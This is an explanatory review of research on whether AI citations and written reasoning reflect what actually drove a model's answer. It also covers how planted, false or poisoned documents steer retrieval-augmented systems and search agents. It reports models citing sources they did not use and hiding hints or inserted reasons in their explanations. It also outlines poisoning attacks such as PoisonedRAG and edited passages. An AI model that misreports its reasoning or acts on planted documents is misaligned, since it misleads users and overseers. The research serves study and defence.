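Ideally, checking would raise trust in correct answers and lower it in incorrect ones, and two studies found signs of this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, while clickable sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window showing the steps and results of the data analysis behind a claim. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate.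 For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the code, perhaps because the window was easier to understand.

Telling readers directly about an answer's weaknesses can also help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers choose which of two answers they trusted more, first without information about sources and then with it. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the information and in 165 with it. But the notes on the weaker answers were unusually frank, with some describing the answer as having "no traceable origin" and others listing points it might have missed. Łajewska and Balog knew which answers were weak because they had made them that way, but a deployed system would first have to detect the weakness.

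Even with those notes, workers did not always choose the better answer. Some preferred a weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some dismissed sources as unnecessary for questions of opinion. An explanation that plays down a scam could appeal to recipients in the same way, since it is easy to read and reassuring.

Checking a citation works best when the source is missing, is irrelevant or contradicts the claim. It would help less with the bank message, because a reader who checked the reassuring explanation would find the word "suspended" in the message, as cited. To see the problem, they would have to already know that scammers use the word to create urgency.

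## Testing whether a model used the source it cites

A reader who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the claim, but not whether the model used the source to write it. The explanation about drug A would look the same either way. Researchers can find out only by changing the model's input or examining its internal computations.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the retrieved document it points to supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Groundedness scores and citation checks do not test for that causal effect.

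In their example, a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and has two passages it could cite, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the nightlife passage is wrong. Citing the passage about the capital is correct, but it is faithful only if that passage helped produce the answer. A model that answered from its training and then searched for a passage that agreed would give the same citation, which is called post-rationalization.

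Because nobody can observe the causal effect directly, Wallat and colleagues derived two predictions that should hold for any faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its claim or reach it by another route. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same. The first prediction is hard to test from outside, because a model that switches to another passage or to its memory may still give the same answer, so they tested the second.

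### Planting the answer's words in another passage

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions were 1,444 real ones from users, which Wikipedia pages could answer. One of them asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, and the test went like this:

1. The model received the question and five passages. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
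2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They ran the model again with the altered passage among the others.
4. They checked whether the new answer cited the altered passage for the same words. It cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

The Nixon passage does not state that Weathers played anyone, so the model seems to have cited it because the words matched. The researchers repeated the test with three kinds of passage:

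| Passage that received the words | Tests | Original statement reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues report the figures of 12, 57 and 55 percent after discarding the tests in which the original statement did not reappear, because citations for different statements are hard to compare. The last column keeps those tests in the total, so its rates are minimums.

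In the experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), researchers planted the answer's words in a passage, and the model then cited that passage up to 57 percent of the time. The abstract of this published version reports that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment does not establish that, because ordinary documents do not contain planted words. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

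The published version also checks whether the altered passages lacked the claims. When Command R+ had cited an altered passage, the researchers ran it again with only that passage. The model repeated its original statement 14 to 21 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 to 40 percent when given passages it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a much higher figure for the original passages, and they suggest that unstable wording and unfaithful original citations both lowered it. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

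### What the citation would have done anyway

A model might have cited an altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. On the second run the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

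To isolate the effect of the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan subtract one rate from another:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term depends on how the researchers chose the passage. It is zero if they chose a retrieved passage that the model's original answer did not cite for the claim. Deleting the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers ran the model without randomness, so it repeats its original answer, which does not cite the passage for that claim.

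Some planted passages replaced ones that the model had already cited for another sentence. If the researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the second term, which is the control, is 100 percent for this group because they picked passages that the original answer cites. The model cited the planted passages 79 to 90 percent of the time. Although that rate is high, subtracting the control gives a negative result, between −10 and −21 percentage points, because the second run sometimes dropped a citation that the first had included.

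Counting only the citation on the claim itself removes this problem. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations that way, so the 100 percent control does not undermine their 55 percent figure.

Random passages needed a real control run, because swapping in a passage from another question changes the input even without planted words. The effect was tiny. Across all the models and datasets, the control runs cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. The table gives the attributable rates for the Qwen model, counting only the citation on the claim itself:

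| Dataset | Relevant but uncited (%) | Random (%) | Cited for something else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

Planting four words in a relevant but uncited passage moved about one citation in seven on two of the Wikipedia datasets and about one in 34 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has longer answers and draws on web pages, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference matters. The figures in the last column are less certain for the Wikipedia datasets, where few questions produced a suitable passage.

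These rates do not replace the 57 percent for Command R+, because the studies used different models and rules. A rough comparison is possible on Natural Questions, since both studies used it and Khan and Bhuyan kept every test in the total. The two models cited random passages at similar rates, at least 9 percent for Command R+ and 11 percent for Qwen, but Command R+ cited relevant passages much more often, at least 39 percent against 14 percent. One likely reason is that Command R+ cites about three documents for each statement, so it could cite an altered passage along with the real source, whereas Qwen had to cite it in place of the real source.

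Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None of them did significantly better than the original model on any dataset, and R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9 percent. The samples were large enough that a drop of 7 points would probably have shown up, so the training is unlikely to have halved the 14 percent rate, but a smaller improvement is possible. This makes sense, since the training did not penalize wrong citations. The agents were also given five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, so they may behave differently in normal use.

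### Whether citing the altered passage is a mistake

After the researchers plant the words, the altered passage contains part of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, so citing one that contains the answer's words could count as following instructions. They acknowledge this interpretation but did not check a sample by hand to see how often it applies.

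The Batman episode is a fairly plausible source to cite. Its plot summary is about the Joker, so a reader who reached the fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" could guess the missing word, although the article about Ledger is a much better source. Citing a speech by Nixon for the cast of *Rocky* is much harder to excuse. The random passages therefore give clearer evidence of a mistake, and their rates are lower, at 12 percent for Command R+ and 2 to 11 percent for Qwen.

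Even a clearly wrong citation does not show that the answer came from memory. The article about Ledger was available in both runs, so the model could have taken the answer from it and then chosen a citation by matching words. An ordinary citation check could also catch many of these errors, since the Nixon passage does not support the claim.

The test also misses the case that most worries Wallat and colleagues. A model that recalls an answer and then carefully finds the passage that best supports it would ignore the planted words and pass. The test does show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. In ordinary use, choosing a passage by matching words would often turn up one that supports the claim, so the citation would look sound.

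### Removing the cited source

A more direct approach is to take the cited document away and see whether the model still makes the claim. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives a standard form of this test:

score = Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed)

A score near 1 means that the model makes the claim only when it has the document, and a score near 0 means that removing the document changes little. A model that used the document can still get a low score in two common situations.

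Suppose the search returns excerpt 1, which states that drug A raises bleeding risk, and a leaflet that states the same thing. The table gives invented probabilities that the assistant makes this claim:

| Excerpts supplied | Model that doesn't know the fact | Model that knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt 1 and the leaflet | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only the leaflet | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Only excerpt 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
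| Neither | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing excerpt 1 gives a score of only 0.01 for the first model, even though that model depends heavily on having one of the two texts. Removing both gives 0.85, which shows the dependence but not which text the model used. For the second model, removing both gives only 0.05. That model may still have taken the fact from excerpt 1 when it was present and used memory when it was not.

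Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much duplicate evidence matters in long documents. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the answer, 92 percent, also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. About a fifth of the questions in one benchmark and 28 percent in another had a duplicate like this outside the marked evidence.

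The researchers then covered the evidence with gray boxes, or replaced it with a placeholder for the text-only model, and asked again. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Duplicated fact, marked place hidden (%) | Duplicated fact, every known place hidden (%) | Fact in one place, hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
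| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers about duplicated facts, hiding the marked evidence did not change the answer, but hiding every known copy made it wrong. Removing only the marked evidence would not have shown that the answer depended on the document. There were only 25 to 32 such answers per model, and the researchers deliberately chose questions with duplicates, so the rates do not describe documents in general. Some answers stayed correct because the figure was still visible in a picture or logo that the researchers had not covered.

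Removing many random combinations of passages and estimating each passage's contribution does not solve the problem. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with ContextCite on facts that had duplicates, the marked passage received about a third of the credit it would otherwise get, and the copies shared the rest. Hiding all the copies together is a better test of whether an answer depends on the document, but it cannot identify which copy the model used.

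### Changing what the source states

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change a fact instead of removing it. They find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles, so that the model can't get the original from a duplicate. Then they ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, they count the claim as coming from the passages, and if it repeats the original, they count it as coming from memory.

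They tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest model to 13.3 percent in the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, so size was not the only influence. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

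The rate also depends on how far the new value is from the true one. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6 percent of claims came from memory when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2 percent at 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. A model may normally rely on a passage but use memory instead when the date is implausible. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's output included both the false and true values and a comment that the source seemed wrong. The test therefore measures whether a model uses memory or the passage when the two conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree.

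A model that knows a fact may still answer from the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without passages for 220 claims, but when the passages gave a false value, it adopted that value for 191 of them. This makes it difficult to detect which claims came from memory. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. It scored a claim from memory higher than a claim from the passages 79 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. But it mainly detects what the model already knew, and at best 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from memory.

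Entailment checkers did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, where the checker gets the same claim and passage whether the model relied on memory or the source. But in this experiment, the passages no longer contained the value in the claims from memory. A good checker should have detected that the dates differed, so part of the failure was due to the checkers.

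Whether it matters that a model used the source it cites depends on what the reader wants from the citation. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. That would remove a useful link for a reader who only wants to verify the claim. The claim's origin matters more when documents change. If a hospital corrects its leaflet on drug A, staff will expect the assistant's answers to change too, but the assistant may repeat the old claim from memory and cite the new leaflet.

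### Inside the model

All of these tests infer the cause of a citation from the model's inputs and outputs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined the internal components that produce citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model one question and one document at a time. In one run, the question asked for Uganda's capital, and the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other, the document stated an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They selected pairs in which the model cited the relevant document but not the unrelated one.

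They then used activation patching, which copies the internal values of one component from one run into the other. If values from the relevant run make the model more likely to cite in the unrelated run, that component contributes to citing. They measured the contribution like this:

score = (D with patch − D unrelated) / (D relevant − D unrelated)

D is how strongly the model prefers the opening bracket of a citation to a full stop. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

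No single component controls citation. In the early layers, the model marks "Uganda" in the document and carries that mark to "Uganda" in the question. Many components in the middle layers then add to the signal, and later ones turn it into a preference for the bracket. Corrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60 percent of the citing behavior, but restoring any one of them typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent.

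The researchers confirmed the effect by adjusting the components directly. Strengthening them by 20 percent produced over 90 percent of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no change in its answers. Weakening the most important ones removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

The internal representation of the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. It should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely on shortcuts such as matching names. That would fit the planting tests, in which the plot summary already shared the names "Batman" and "Joker" with the question.

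The evidence for parallel processes is incomplete because the experiments did not trace how the model produces the answer. The choice of documents also favored name matching, since the unrelated documents were about other subjects and recognizing "Uganda" was enough to tell the two kinds apart. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. Strengthening the same components on questions with several documents also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent, which suggests that these components do more than place citations.

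### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

The same doubt applies to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, even if the sources support every step.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found that models often use the reasoning steps they write. Their puzzles require a model to follow a chain of made-up facts about made-up names, so it cannot recall the answer from training. They replaced the model's internal values at one written step with values from a run in which that step named something else. If the model relies on the step, its final answer should change to a specific other name. Qwen3-4B's answer did so 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they put the same values in a random place. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68 percent on two-step puzzles to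 30 percent on six-step ones.

Editing the step's written text instead gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88.2 percent. This may be because a model can reread edited text and follow it, even if its original computation did not depend on that step. Tests that only edit text may therefore overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

Results on medical exam questions look much worse. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 such questions. When they blacked out part of a question that the model's reasoning had relied on, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. As in other removal tests, the answer can stay the same even if the model used the removed text, because the patient's other symptoms may point to the same diagnosis or the model may remember similar questions.

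Their test with hints avoids that problem. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

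Asking the model directly does not reliably reveal the cause either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the private reasoning of three open models. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century because the model hated humans. The models included the expected item over 99 percent of the time without such insertions, but only 8 to 26 percent of the time with them. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models mentioned the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 percent of cases. They often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

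The models reported the influence more often when the inserted reason sounded sensible, in 14 to 71 percent of cases depending on the model. Inserted text is artificial, so these rates may not apply to reasoning a model writes itself. But they are a reason not to settle the question about drug A by asking the assistant whether it used the excerpts.

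## Explanations grounded in false or planted sources

Even if a model takes its claim directly from the excerpt it cites, the claim is only as reliable as that excerpt. Suppose an explanation about drug A makes three claims: two about bleeding risk, and the advice for a patient with a recent stent. Then suppose someone replaces the true excerpt on stents with a false one telling these patients to stop the drug. A perfect checker would give these scores:

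| Excerpt on stents | Advice in the explanation | Groundedness | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: do not stop drug A | Do not stop | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| False: stop drug A | Stop | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| False: stop drug A | Do not stop (from memory) | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The first two explanations get the same score because the checker compares claims only with the excerpts. The third gives the right advice but scores lower because it does not follow the false excerpt. Retrieval from a reliable collection can reduce errors, but the score does not show whether the collection is reliable.

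### The same question with different documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on the documents it receives. The documents came from Wikipedia and were not false, but some contained the dangerous information that the questions asked for. The test is still useful here because it changes only the documents, not the model or the question.

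The researchers used 346 questions in 20 categories, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions. The model received no documents, a set in which one document contained the dangerous answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or a random set on safe topics. The table shows how often each model gave the dangerous answer:

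| Model | No documents (%) | Answer in a document (%) | On topic, no answer (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models gave the dangerous answer far more often when a document contained it. Three safety classifiers separately rated the responses, and the researchers counted a response as harmful if at least two flagged it. Every model also gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer and least often with random documents. With on-topic documents, the rate of harmful responses stayed at or below its original level for three models, rose slightly for Phi-4 and rose clearly for Qwen.

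In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given documents on the topic, it wrote that they did not contain the information, then answered anyway. A groundedness check should flag that answer, because no excerpt supports it. When a document did contain the information, Qwen's answer was also dangerous, but it would pass the same check.

The low rates with random documents do not show that the models became more cautious. When asked about violent advice in a named book, Phi-4 refused because the request was harmful if it had no documents. When given random documents, mostly about gardening, it declined because they did not mention the book. In that case, it could answer the same request once the search finds the right page.

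These were small models without the filters that a commercial service might add, and the researchers ran the test once. The safety classifiers often disagreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.66). But the main effect is large and appears in all five models.

### From five planted texts to one edited statement

Attackers can also add their own documents to a RAG system's collection. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) described planting texts that make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the defenses the researchers tried were insufficient. A large collection offers little protection because the model sees only the few excerpts the search returns. A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needed only one planted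 text per question.

Success rates like these can include questions that the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, excluded those by counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, then counted how often the model switched to that answer. One version of the prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let it rely on its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with it. These are the results on English medical exam questions:

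| System | Switched when told to trust the documents (%) | Switched when free to overrule them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 8.2 |
| Seven models used through online services, including these two (average) | 24.0 | 11.1 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (average) | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Four trained search agents (average) | 49.9 | 40.1 |

Developers often tell a model to rely on its excerpts to make its answers better grounded. In this test, the instruction made all fifteen systems more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one that matched the edited passage. It helped little when the documents were accurate. Among the seven online models, average accuracy with unedited documents was 1.9 percentage points higher with the instruction on the medical questions and almost unchanged on general trivia. In a separate test, two 8-billion-parameter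 models also showed no clear increase in how often they corrected a wrong answer when given accurate documents.

Human reviewers judged 88 percent of 1,000 of the edited passages to be sound, and the instruction had a slightly larger effect on those. The switching rates may understate the risk on unfamiliar subjects, because a model that has not learned the answer has no information that contradicts the false statement.

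Attackers can also target the checker. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that manipulate the verdicts of language models used as judges.

### False stories in AI search

In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots with web access. They asked 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*.

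*Le Point* had published no such report. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. If its excerpts included a page that repeated the story, a checker could have found support for both the claim and the attribution to *Le Point*.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages did so less often, and Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Microsoft responded that its AI services' answers were grounded in search results. Even if that is accurate, an answer grounded in search results can still repeat a false story that the search found. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

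The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries did so more often. The results therefore do not show that AI search is generally worse than ordinary search. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

Some people plant false material to influence AI answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, aiming to influence chatbots more than human readers. Euronews (2025) reported that some chatbots had cited Russian disinformation campaigns as sources.

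Small groups can also plant false sources. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to Reddit users who post invented stories to mislead AI models, and partly to the AI making false connections between sources. A groundedness check might catch a false connection, but it would pass an accurate summary of an invented post.

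### Outdated and conflicting documents

An explanation can repeat a false claim even if nobody meant to deceive, as with the earlier example of the outdated leaflet on operation B. Two documents can also disagree without either being false. A January list of certified suppliers might include a company that lost its certificate in February. A claim from the January list is accurate if it includes the date but may mislead if it says only that the company is certified, and the checker could pass both versions.

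*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how AI research agents handle a real conflict between sources. One of its 100 tasks was to find the supplier that held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, covering matters such as certificates, deliveries and payments, led to Brindle Components, but no single record named it as the answer. The researchers then added a short trade-press review that wrongly named Orison Fabrication. The table shows the accuracy of the four agents that did well without such false documents:

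| Model running the agent | True records only (%) | False document added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

A checker that compares the answer with one document at a time would reject Brindle because no single record supports it, and would accept the wrong answer, Orison, with a higher score because the review names it.

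The researchers found that agents tended to search less and see fewer of the records when they gave the false answer. They also proved that stopping early can be enough to cause such failures, even in an agent that always answers correctly once it has found evidence against the false claim. If finding that evidence takes m steps, and the agent stops before each step with probability s, it will give the false answer with probability

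1 − (1 − s)^m

For example, an agent that needs three steps and has a 30 percent chance of stopping before each one will give the false answer about 66 percent of the time. Allowing it more searches would not help once it has stopped. But early stopping is only part of the explanation, because some agents gave the false answer even after their searches had returned decisive evidence against it.

These tasks are harder than many real searches because the researchers made the false answer easy to find and the true one laborious to work out. The size of the drop also depends on the agent software. With different software, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66.

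### When the search misses the decisive document

A model can't detect a conflict if the search returns only one side of it, for example if it misses the excerpt on stents. On the harmless questions that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used for comparison, the five models were right 82 to 92 percent of the time when the documents contained the answer. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 percent when the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the number that contained the answer. The models may have lacked the evidence in some cases and failed to use it in others.

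Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. These results are similarly difficult to explain. A correction existed by the later tests, but the search may not have retrieved it or the model may not have used it.

Research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, found more errors on subjects where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR. A better search can help on such subjects only if someone has published a reliable account.

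### Ranking the sources

One remedy is to rate how trustworthy each document is, which a groundedness score does not do. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a model gives every document a credibility score from 0 to 10. The researchers also tested an ideal version that always gives Wikipedia documents a 10 and the false documents they planted a 1. This version shows the method's upper limit, because a real system has no advance information about which documents are false.

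Chatbots sometimes assess sources without a separate score. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A reader learns more from that answer than from a citation to a page that gives the number.

Ranking by reputation fails if someone imitates a reputable source, as the makers of the *Le Point* video did. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that a source's authority and presentation style affected how often research agents accepted a false conclusion. On average, adding one misleading document raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0 to 54.7 percent. Other models consistently classified the documents as misleading when asked to check them, so the falsehoods were possible to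 recognize. Defenses applied before and after the agents' research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Search companies also try to remove manipulative pages before a model sees them. Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. But in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) points to a Cornell Tech paper on why this is difficult to enforce.

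A credible source can also be unsafe or out of date. The dangerous documents in the *RAG-Safety-Bench* test came from Wikipedia, the source that *ReliableRAG*'s ideal version trusts completely. An old hospital leaflet could get a high credibility score and still give outdated advice.

### Comparing independent sources

Comparing sources supplements a groundedness score by searching for excerpts that contradict the claim and, if several sources agree on it, checking whether they reached it independently. If three sources each have a 10 percent chance of making a particular error, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 percent if they are independent, but 10 percent if two of them copied the first.

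Attackers can make sources appear to agree. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten agents on false product claims at three levels of persuasiveness, keeping the number of planted pages the same. The agents became worse at recognizing the false evidence as the claims became more plausible and seemed better corroborated. Agents that could search and open pages themselves resisted the false claims much better than those that received all the text at once. But once an agent had accepted a false claim, checking it often did not lead to a correct answer.

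In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, by contrast, adding more misleading documents after the first had little effect. The two findings are compatible because this study varied the amount of false evidence, while the other varied how convincing it looked. Neither finding supports treating the number of agreeing pages as a measure of reliability.

Checking a claim against retrieved documents before answering can still help. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers retrieved documents from reliable sources and instructed the model to refuse requests that the documents contradicted. This sharply reduced how often the model produced misinformation. However, the check was most accurate for claims about the United States, so it may protect people elsewhere less.

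### Declining when the excerpts are insufficient

Even a good comparison may not settle the question, in which case the system should search again or decline to answer. A sufficiency test measures whether the evidence settles the question, which a groundedness score does not.

*DRNOISE* includes a precise version of this test, which lists every answer still compatible with the true facts an agent has found. The evidence is sufficient only if one answer remains. Suppose the agent finds that Orison's safety certificate had expired, but has not yet checked the deliveries of Brindle and another certified supplier. It can reject the review that names Orison, but it cannot yet choose between the other two suppliers.

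The test would also catch the gap in the advice about drug A, because the two excerpts on bleeding are compatible with either stopping or continuing the drug. The assistant should therefore search again, even if the first search returned no warning about stents.

Refusing to answer can make a chatbot less useful, and developers have moved away from it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on NewsGuard's tests of ten leading AI tools on false news claims. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as the tools gained web search, their refusal rate fell from 31 percent to zero and the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. The share that debunked the claim also rose, from about 51 to 65 percent if every response falls into one of these three categories. Fewer refusals do not explain the whole increase in falsehoods, because among the prompts the tools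 answered, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from about 26 to 35 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

A sufficiency test cannot protect against a convincing false document. *DRNOISE* could count only the true facts because the researchers had written the records themselves. A deployed system would have to count whatever its search returned. If the results included the false excerpt telling patients with a recent stent to stop drug A, only one answer would remain, and the system would have no reason to decline to answer.
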